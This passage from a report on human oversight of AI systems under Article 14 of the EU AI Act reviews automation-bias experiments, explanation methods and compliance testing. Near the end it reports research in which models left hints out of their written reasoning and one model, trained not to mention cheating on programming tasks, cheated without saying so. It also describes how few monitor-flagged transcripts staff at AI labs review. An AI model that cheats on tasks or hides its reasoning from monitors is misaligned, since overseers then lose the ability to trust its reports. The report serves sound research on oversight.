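Some of the clearest experiments on automation bias come from medicine, where researchers can check the answers. In Dratsch and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below shows the result of the formula for d′, with a right rating after a wrong suggestion counted as a hit and a wrong rating after a right suggestion counted as a false alarm.

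| Radiologists | Right rating after a right suggestion | Right rating after a wrong suggestion | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

By this measure, the inexperienced radiologists could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The measure slightly understates how often radiologists noticed errors, because someone who noticed one might still have chosen another wrong category on the multi-category rating scale. But even in the most experienced group, more than half of the wrong suggestions led to a wrong rating.

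Bauer cites a second medical experiment, by Wang and colleagues (2023), as an example of the oversight failure that Article 14(4)(b) is meant to address. Forty clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on 200 MRI scans, once with AI help and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. Bauer reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors made with AI help.

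The clinicians made 290 errors in 8,000 readings with the AI. In 132 of them, a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing the AI's wrong one. The AI also corrected 833 mistakes, and the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. The AI alone was right about 91 per cent of the time, so the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone.

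In the study's totals, clinicians still reached the right diagnosis 67 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong (the hit rate), compared with 77 per cent for the same scans without the AI. When the AI was right, they went wrong in fewer than 1 per cent of readings. Together, these rates give a d′ of about 2.9, far above the radiologists' in the mammogram experiment. Clinicians who change their minds between two readings for no particular reason also add to the 132, and nobody repeated the unaided reading to measure how often this happens.

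Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI when its displayed confidence was low. The AI still misled them most often when its confidence was low. In later interviews, every clinician denied having been misled. An employer therefore can't rely on its recruiters to say whether they follow the ranking tool too readily.

### Is the pair better than the AI alone?

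Wang and colleagues' result is unusual. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. This fits the condition that overseers help when they are more accurate than the tool, since less accurate overseers will often reverse right answers.

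The meta-analysis covers many tasks in which people used AI as an adviser, so it is only indirect evidence about trained overseers. It does show that the choice of comparison matters. If a vendor reports that recruiters make better decisions with its tool than without it, this shows that the tool helps recruiters, but not that they catch its errors.

People can also give the AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient's context did. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own judgements. Both draw partly on the same image, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than the radiologists assumed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either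 to a person or to the AI.

A retail chain might let an AI tool invite clearly qualified applicants to interview and have recruiters decide the rest. This arrangement would suit a busy employer, but the cases left entirely to the AI could fall under the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions.

### Discrimination is harder to notice

A wrong diagnosis is visible on the scan, but a discriminatory ranking may look reasonable in every individual case because the evidence is in the pattern across cases. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, the overseer's success depends on whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely, and on whether she can pick them out. A recruiter who reads rejected mothers' CVs one at a time may have no usable cue.

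The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination by AI. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Fair advice reduced gender bias in their decisions, although their own biases still influenced them. This suggests that correcting the AI would protect applicants better than asking overseers to compensate for its bias.

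Even an overseer with the full statistics may not know whether a result is an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a tool that selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men. If ten women and ten men applied, the difference is one person. The provider may have set a threshold for unfairness that this result crosses, but it is unclear whether the threshold binds the employer's overseer. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can calculate what share of errors she catches or easily prove that automation bias swayed her.

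### What override rates reveal

Employers can count overrides much more easily than errors. The override rate combines hits and false alarms:

override rate = p · H + (1 − p) · F

The recruiter in the example overrides 12.5 per cent of outputs and more than doubles the errors. An override rate of 5 per cent could come from a perfect overseer who reverses exactly the 50 wrong recommendations, or from one who reverses 50 at random and leaves about 95 errors. A rate near zero may mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is reading its outputs. The interruption rates that Anthropic published for its coding agent are ambiguous in the same way.

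At the companies building the most advanced AI, people never see most of the activity they could override. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) infers from OpenAI's voluntary reporting that the company escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its internal coding agents' work records for review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and staff review about 50 of them, which implies that people review at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

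These review rates don't measure how well reviewers judge what they read, but they do limit what human review can achieve. An error can be corrected this way only if the monitor flags it, a person opens the file and that person recognises the problem, so the overall hit rate is the product of all three shares. Staff presumably open the most alarming transcripts, which would make them much more likely to catch serious errors than ordinary ones.

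### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, reported in 2022 that the 41 policy documents he examined from around the world depend on people to correct algorithms, although research gives little reason to believe that people can do so reliably. He argued that these policies fail to help and also do harm. A promise of human oversight makes a flawed system easier to adopt, because officials can present the overseer as the safeguard. When the system harms someone, the blame tends to fall on the overseer, who had little control over it, rather than on the agency that bought it and the company that built it.

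Green would require an institution to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before using it. Before the ranking tool could reject anyone, the retail chain would have to show that its recruiters catch enough of the tool's errors.

The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article for general readers, suggests that oversight may create unwarranted trust. Aoki (2021) found that telling people about a human in the loop raises their initial trust in an AI system. This added trust is dangerous if the human can't catch the system's mistakes.

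One reply is that the evidence is mixed. In the knee study, people caught most of the AI's errors and rarely changed its right answers to wrong ones. Another reply is that Green's evidence mainly concerns individual decisions, while an overseer also watches for malfunctions. A recruiter with a d′ of 1.53 for single CVs may still notice at once that the tool has rejected every applicant that morning and stop the tool, which she couldn't do if she were removed from the process.

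Neither reply answers his demand for proof. Article 14 does not expressly require the provider to measure how many errors overseers catch.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, respond to such criticism by asking what an overseer would need in order to reduce risk. They propose four conditions, all of which she must meet:

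| Condition | What it means | How the recruiter might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | Her override button works only after the email has gone |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | She sees a score but not the CV |
| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out | She is exhausted after 300 files |
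| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests | Her bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly |

Under a common philosophical account of responsibility, an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. This bears on Green's point about blame. If the retail chain gave the recruiter no usable information, she lacked epistemic access, and it would be wrong to hold her morally responsible for an error she could not have recognised. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility may follow different rules.

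The conditions can help explain why an oversight arrangement fails, but they include no thresholds. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. A provider could check the ranking tool against every condition and still not know whether the recruiter catches 20 per cent of errors or 80 per cent.

The conditions also need to hold over time. People reasonably turn their attention elsewhere when a system works well, and after a long period without bad consequences they may develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". Bauer likewise argues that people's ability to oversee a system declines precisely when the system is good. The recruiter's hit rate in her first week may therefore be a poor guide to her hit rate a year later.

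### Fewer cases, chosen better

Sending the recruiter fewer cases gives her more time for each, and if the cases are well chosen, her review can also reduce the number of errors instead of increasing it. Suppose software sends her 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 20 per cent of the right ones. She then reads 230 files instead of 1,000, and 40 of them contain an error. With the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, she catches 24 errors and reverses 19 right recommendations, so the total number of errors falls to 45 instead of rising to 115. The extra time may also improve her judgement.

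The filter limits how many errors she can catch, because ten of them never reach her. It could also be biased. If it passes on fewer of the wrongful rejections of people who took parental leave, she will catch fewer errors in the group that most needs the check.

Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. This method has produced more accurate decisions on certain tasks. Wang and colleagues simulated a simpler filter that hid the AI's diagnosis wherever it was more likely to mislead than to correct. The filter would have cut misleading events from 132 to 77 while losing 27 of the 833 corrections. They tested the rule on the same readings they derived it from, so it would probably do less well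 on new ones.

Software can also speed up checking. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing cases in which a court may rule against someone who never responded to a claim. Reviewers' average accuracy improved by 6.0 per cent, and they spent over 25 per cent less time on each legal requirement. The original problem remains on a smaller scale, because reviewers must also notice the assistant's errors.

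### Deciding before seeing the output

Seeing a score influences how people read the evidence. Someone who has seen a high risk score for a defendant, for example, tends to notice the facts that support it. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-review tool that prevents this by making reviewers complete their own evaluation before they see the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences.

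Baum and Laux argue that a human's value as an independent check often depends on whether she forms her own judgement or bases it on the machine's output. For example, a recruiter who writes "invite" before seeing the system's recommendation has a reason to question a rejection. According to Sterz and colleagues, making people think about a case before they decide partly counters their tendency to follow the system's score, but people accept such systems less readily.

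The main drawback is that the tool saves the recruiter no reading if she assesses all 400 CVs first. The chain could use this procedure only for borderline applicants and a random sample of the rest. This would also let it estimate how often the tool and an unassisted recruiter disagree. She would still need time to investigate each disagreement, because her first impression may be the wrong one.

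### Training and the freedom to disagree

Practice on examples of the system's errors can help people recognise such errors later, but Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of training as inconsistent. The knee study shows why a briefing may not be enough, since its clinicians were swayed even after seeing wrong diagnoses and hearing a warning. Knowledge of the task itself seems to matter more. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, and non-specialists in the knee study were much more easily swayed than specialists. Experience was not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may have other causes. Even so, an employer that assigns oversight to its most junior recruiter is probably choosing the person the tool will sway most easily.

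The experienced recruiter also has to feel free to act on what she sees. Accountability can make overseers more attentive, but it can discourage them from intervening if only interventions need justifying. Suppose the retail chain requires a written report for each override but not for each acceptance. A recruiter who is 60 per cent sure that the tool is wrong may then accept its recommendation to avoid the paperwork. The chain could instead ask for reasons for a random sample of overrides and acceptances, and keep override counts out of her performance review.

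A recruiter's other duties can also discourage her from overriding the tool. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who has to invite only the best candidates but also prevent unfairness, which may mean inviting people who look less suitable. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews and workshops, professionals tended to put their company's interests first and wanted guidance on when to override. With a written rule, such as "always restore an applicant whose CV the tool failed to read", the recruiter would not have to defend that choice each time.

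### A second reviewer

Article 14(5) requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric match, such as a face in a crowd matched to a database, before the deployer acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt only where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate, but these are among the uses where a false match can do the most harm.

The effect of a second person depends on how the two opinions combine. Take 1,000 matches, 5 per cent of them false, and two independent reviewers with the hit and false-alarm rates from the first example. Under Article 14(5), either one can block a match. For comparison, the last row shows a rule under which both must agree before they overturn an output:

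| Rule | Errors caught (of 50) | Right outputs reversed (of 950) | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| Either can overturn | 42 | about 180 | about 188 |
| Both must agree to overturn | 18 | about 10 | about 42 |

The Article 14(5) rule leaves the most errors, but nearly all of them are true matches that nobody acts on. It lets through only eight false matches, compared with 20 after a single review. Missing more true matches is worthwhile if acting on a false one would mean detaining an innocent person.

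For the ranking tool, where a wrong decision in either direction hurts an applicant, requiring both recruiters to agree on a change works better. It also adds little work, because the second recruiter reads only the 125 files that the first wants to change. The system should forward these files automatically, since having to persuade a colleague each time would give the first recruiter another reason not to disagree with the tool.

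All these figures hold only if reviewers make their mistakes independently. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake. Someone who knows that a colleague has confirmed a match may also check it less carefully, so the second reviewer should not see the first one's answer. According to Recital 73, it can be enough for the system's logs to record the two checks automatically. The deployer could check the same logs for matches that a reviewer confirmed within a second or two of opening the file.

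## Do explanations help people judge an output?

An overseer has to judge whether an output is right. Many products show an explanation with the output, meaning information presented as the reason the system produced it. In most experiments, explanations have made people more willing to accept an output but not much better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. They do help in some tasks, mainly where they make the output quick to check.

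### What a score of 0.8 leaves open

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability. The word often covers several properties. It helps an overseer to separate what an output means, why the system produced it and whether it is right.

Suppose the ranking tool gives an applicant for the store manager's job 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

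| Question | A useful answer for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| What does the score mean? | It measures how closely the CV matches the job description |
| Why did the tool give it? | "Stock control" and "team of six" raised it most |
| Is it right? | The CV shows that she has run a shop, but not that she has managed a budget |

What the score means depends on how the tool calculates it. Some tools ask a language model for a recommendation directly, according to Punzi and colleagues. Others compare the CV and the job description as lists of numbers, often by treating each list as an arrow and taking the cosine of the angle between them:

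similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the list for the CV and b is the list for the job description. A similarity of 0.8 means that the two lists, treated as arrows, point about 37 degrees apart. It does not mean that the applicant meets 80 per cent of the requirements or has an 80 per cent chance of doing the job well. If nearly everyone who applies scores between 0.75 and 0.85, then 0.8 is an ordinary score. If a language model simply writes "0.8", the number may not be on any defined scale.

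The recruiter has to know what the score means and judge whether it is right, but she often doesn't need to know why the tool gave it. If the tool rejects someone who plainly ran a shop for ten years, she can override the rejection and leave the provider's engineers to find the cause. Most explanation methods address the cause. That helps an engineer repairing the tool or a compliance officer looking for discrimination, but the person deciding on one applicant needs different information.

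### How the main kinds of explanation work

The most direct explanation is a model simple enough to read. Suppose the tool used this formula:

score = 0.2 + 0.05 × years of unbroken retail work (up to 8) + 0.2 for managing staff

The recruiter can check by hand that an applicant with eight years and management experience gets 0.8. But the formula doesn't show what it leaves out, such as experience with budgets, and she may overlook that the word "unbroken" penalises people who took parental leave. Simple models can also be crude. Punzi and colleagues note that tools based on weighted keywords are comparatively transparent but poor at capturing meaning, so such a tool might miss an applicant who wrote "ran the shop" instead of "managed".

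Importance scores estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. LIME, a popular method, makes many copies of a text with some words removed, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. For images, software can cover one patch at a time and draw a heat map of the patches that mattered most. These scores can miss parts of the input that matter. If a CV mentions "manager" twice, deleting either mention alone may leave the output unchanged, so neither looks important.

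A tool can also show similar past cases, or the training examples that influenced the model most. The recruiter might see three past applicants with similar CVs who became good managers. She doesn't see similar applicants who did badly, or those the chain never hired. If earlier recruiters were biased, the examples will seem to support repeating their decisions.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the output, such as "without the management course, the score would fall to 0.6". Software searches for small changes like this and usually finds several, so a provider could show the one about the course and leave out one saying that filling a gap in 2021 would raise the score to 0.9. People seem to like the format. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the medical research, describes an experiment in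 which counterfactuals scored higher than two kinds of importance score on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The 118 participants were not medical experts, and none of these measures shows whether someone would catch an error.

Cited sources point to the passages behind an output, such as a line in the CV. Some systems find the passages first and write the answer from them, while others attach sources to a finished answer. Both kinds can cite a passage that does not support the claim, or omit one that contradicts it. Sources also help only the people who open them, and participants in Kim and colleagues' study clicked a link for only about a third of their questions.

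Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and any language model can write a justification afterwards. These explanations are easy to read, but they may repeat the answer's mistakes or describe a process that never took place. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the intermediate steps instead of the full text.

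### Experiments before language models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some people saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The formula had either two features or eight.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions on ordinary apartments any more closely than other participants did, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. Everyone then saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to ordinary American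 levels, gave the same result.

Other researchers had reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that eight such experiments shared a weakness: the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that persuades people to follow it will raise their accuracy, even if they don't understand the explanation.

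They therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, and recruited 1,626 people to classify beer or book reviews or answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people with the AI's help were right 89 per cent of the time without explanations and 88 per cent when the words that most influenced the AI were highlighted. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, they tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

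With the book reviews, however, people made slightly better decisions when they had explanations, even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes themselves.

Doctors have this problem too. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The researchers then showed them predictions from an ordinary model and from one they had deliberately given a systematic bias. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

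| Model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They did contain a clue to the bias, since they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

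Smaller medical experiments also found that explanations added little benefit beyond the AI's answer. In one that the imaging review describes, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction, but only to 88.5 per cent when the heat map was added. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced them, but adding importance scores did not increase that influence. Whether the explanations affected the doctors' prescriptions was unrelated to how useful the doctors said they were, so a provider can't choose an explanation by asking overseers which one they like.

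Positive results may not show that explanations help people judge an output. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* claims a benefit in its title, but the researchers tested only cases in which the AI's advice was right, so a doctor who accepted all of it would have gotten a perfect score.

### What studies of language models add

Palod and colleagues studied how explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited 25 high school graduates for each of five conditions and gave each person eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with a model's answers, half of them wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The third column below follows from the study's reported accuracy figures.

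| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent correct judgements, so nobody did well. A one-sided argument made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Giving arguments for and against was the only addition that clearly led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

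The evidence for this is thin, though. Each percentage for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements and could easily be off by ten points. Palod and colleagues also conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But on that measure, the group that saw only the answer did worst, at 47.3 per cent, against 40.9 to 43.9 per cent for the others. People shown one-sided arguments or full reasoning did accept more wrong answers, but the increase in right answers accepted was larger.

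Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the effect of explanations depends on the task. In their first study, 27 people had to infer the missing panel in visual puzzles. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. A second study of 100 people doing the same kind of puzzle found no significant difference between showing the AI's answer alone and adding an explanation, a heat map or probabilities.

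The third study used LSAT questions, with 20 people in each condition and an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Final answers right | AI's errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 47.5% |

This is a large improvement, and only the language model's explanations raised people's accuracy above the AI's own. The human explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where they also had no clear benefit. People who read the language model's explanations still missed more than half of its errors. The groups were small. The LSAT study also used a newer model than the puzzle study, so better writing may explain some of the difference in results between the two tasks.

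Explanations can also sway people on questions they could answer for themselves. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible the answers were in 200 pairs of everyday questions and possible answers. The ratings shifted when people read a language model's argument for or against an answer. Similarly, a recruiter who can judge a CV herself may still be persuaded by a fluent argument for rejecting it.

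### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

These mixed results make more sense if explanations help only when they let a person verify the output, as *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues. The paper adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat the same point as a matter of costs and benefits. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's output or simply accept it. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task, many will accept. One way to write this down is that checking is worthwhile for the overseer when:

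p × h × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, h is the chance that the check would reveal an error if there is one, L is her loss from an uncaught error, and c is the effort the check takes. Suppose the ranking tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the recruiter would accept 30 minutes of extra work to avoid an error.

| Check | Time per applicant | Errors it reveals | Value to her |
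|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole CV | 3 minutes | 90% | 1.35 minutes |
| Open the line that the tool relied on | 20 seconds | 60% | 54 seconds |

Reading the whole CV is the better check, but it takes more time than it is worth to her, so she will probably skip it. Opening the line is worth her time, because across 400 applicants it would take just over two hours and reveal 12 of the 20 errors. This calculation counts only her own time, and a wrongly rejected applicant loses much more than 30 minutes, so the employer has to give her time to check and a reason to do so.

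Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the path made no difference, since people could solve those without much help. In large mazes, where following the path was much easier than solving the maze, the path reduced the number of wrong suggestions people accepted. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, because people had to trace them step by step. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents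 rather than one cent.

The account fits several of the other experiments. Someone reading an argument about an LSAT question can check each step against the text. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, which the reader must match to the picture, much like the written directions. The apartment formula didn't help people judge whether a third bathroom was worth the money. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that their participants couldn't check, and no explanation helped much.

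Jabbour and colleagues' result fits this account less well. A highlight on the bones in a scan that should be about the lungs looks like an easily checked clue that the model has gone wrong, but it didn't help the clinicians. Ease of checking is evidently not enough if people don't recognise what the clue means. The account can also become circular if researchers call an explanation easy to check only after it has helped. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this by setting the difficulty in advance, but every wrong path in their mazes visibly broke a rule. Real products lack this advantage, and a wrong score of 0.8 may come with reasons that all look sound.

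### Designs that make people think first

An overseer who judges a case before seeing the AI's answer may also make better use of an explanation. In their third apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people estimate every price before they saw the model. People who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. This comparison is between separate experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed.

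In the fourth experiment, the researchers left out the first estimate and instead showed some people a note saying that an apartment's layout was unusual. The note nearly eliminated the harm done by showing the formula, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the layout. A short note also takes much less effort than a full first estimate.

Interfaces can also force a delay, for example by making users wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced reliance on both wrong and right answers, so overall performance did not improve significantly. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

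Committing to an answer first can also lead people to reject good advice. In Cohen and colleagues' first study, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that they would adopt a conflicting suggestion fell by about 42 per cent. Their final answers were right about half the time, even though they knew that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. A recruiter who has already written "reject" may likewise stick to her decision when the tool correctly disagrees.

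Bansal and colleagues tested an AI that explained only its preferred answer when its confidence was high, but also explained its second choice when its confidence was low. People agreed with these low-confidence answers less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Like Steyvers and colleagues' participants, they may not have known enough to find a better answer.

The apartment experiments support adding a note to the ranking tool's output when a case is unusual, such as a career spent abroad. Arguments for and against the applicant would suit borderline cases, as long as each argument refers to a line in the CV.

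### Does the explanation give the real cause?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually caused the output. Suppose the ranking tool scores an applicant 0.4 and gives "limited retail experience" as the reason. The provider can test this by adding three years of experience to a copy of the CV. If that barely changes the score, but removing a year of parental leave raises it to 0.7, the explanation is unfaithful and hides discrimination behind an acceptable reason. Such tests are imperfect because an edited CV may be unlike any the model has processed before.

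People can't detect unfaithful explanations by reading them. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which users who saw only one kind of explanation trusted unfaithful ones as much as genuine ones.

Evidence from developers is mixed on whether a language model's written reasoning helps people judge its output. In 2025, Anthropic put hints in test questions and checked whether reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. In the same year, OpenAI reported that software reading a model's written reasoning caught cheating on programming tasks more often than software that saw only its actions. But when OpenAI trained the model not to write down its intention to cheat, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. Written reasoning can therefore reveal a problem, but the absence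 of a factor from that reasoning is poor evidence that the factor played no part.

Whether an explanation is faithful to how a model reached its output is separate from whether it helps an overseer. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the explanations showed the irrelevant features that the biased model relied on, but this didn't protect clinicians from its errors. Palod and colleagues had a different model write arguments for and against the first model's answer. These could not have recorded how the first model reached that answer, yet they were among the most helpful additions. Similarly, a recruiter can use a line in the CV to check a score even if the tool never relied on that line, but the provider should then label it "relevant evidence" and not "reason for this score". An unfaithful reason is worse than no reason for the compliance officer, who is looking for discrimination across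 many applicants.

### What Article 14(4)(c) can demand

Point (c) requires that the overseer be able to interpret the output correctly, and mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. It mainly concerns what the output means, and doesn't prescribe any type of explanation or expressly require the system to show why it produced a result. An applicant's right to an explanation comes from a different article and serves a different purpose.

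A provider could try to satisfy point (c) by adding a chart of importance scores to every output. The evidence above suggests this would be a weak argument for compliance, because someone can know which words raised a similarity score and still mistake that score for a probability. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, virtually any implementation could count as compliant.

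Besides naming what the score measures, the interface should at least give its range and state what it doesn't measure. If the tool treats 0.79 and 0.81 differently, the recruiter should also see the cut-off. Beyond that, point (c) is easier to satisfy sensibly if one reads it together with the duty in paragraph 1 to make oversight effective. An overseer who understands a score but has no way to check it can't oversee much. The interface should therefore link the output to the evidence and draw attention to anything unusual or missing. For the applicant with 0.8, the screen might read:

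> Similarity to the job description: 0.80. Half of the applicants for this job scored between 0.74 and 0.83. The score does not predict how well she would do the job.
> Relevant evidence: "managed a team of six" (page 1), "responsible for stock control" (page 2).
> Not found: experience with budgets. She may have described it in other words, so it is worth checking the CV.

The recruiter can check all of this in under a minute without knowing the formula, and the provider doesn't have to claim that the quoted lines caused the score. If the provider does present something as the reason for the score, it should first test whether changing that thing changes the score.

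Point (c) can't reasonably require every overseer to be able to verify every output. Nobody can tell when hiring an applicant whether they will be a good manager in two years. A recruiter can check whether the tool read the CV correctly and applied the criteria, but has to rely on the provider's evidence about how earlier predictions turned out to judge the prediction itself.

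## How can a product's oversight features be tested?

A reviewer can confirm in a minute that the ranking tool has a stop button, but finding out whether recruiters would press it in time requires a test with recruiters. Langer and colleagues describe choosing between these two kinds of check as the main difficulty in testing compliance with Article 14.

### Checklists and tests with people

A checklist turns each legal requirement into an item that an auditor can tick, such as "there is a stop button" or "the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI". Checklists are cheap, and auditors already use them. But a recruiter who has seen a slide on automation bias satisfies the second item even if she accepts every ranking the AI produces. Langer and colleagues also see no limit to how many items a checklist could have or how specific they could get. For example, an auditor could add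 items on the overseer's skills or the longest shift she may work.

Researchers can test oversight by having people monitor the system for a set time and recording whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. This shows whether oversight works, but people trained in psychology or interface research must plan the study and interpret the results. The findings may not apply in other settings, since a person supervising a self-driving car needs to stay vigilant for hours, while a recruiter may need training in ethical judgement. Researchers may also have to repeat the test after the system is updated or the staff change.

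The paper suggests combining checklists with user testing, for example by testing with people when a checklist gives no clear result. But the item "there is a stop button" gets a clear yes, so it would never lead to a test. It would be better to inspect whatever depends only on the software and test whatever depends on a person.

The objection about cost is strongest for general questions, such as which type of explanation best supports oversight, because these may take many studies to answer. A provider has the narrower task of finding out whether recruiters using its screen catch its tool's known faults, and it can do parts of this in an afternoon.

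Testers also have to agree on what counts as an error, which is hard for fairness because its definitions conflict. Before the test, they should decide what result would count as a failure. Langer and colleagues warn that, in hindsight, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement as the best possible one.

### How a provider shows conformity

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment. Under Article 43, the provider of a recruitment tool does this itself, without an outside body. According to Punzi and colleagues, Articles 9 to 15 form the core of the assessment. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and keeps a technical file, which must include a plan for monitoring the product after its release.

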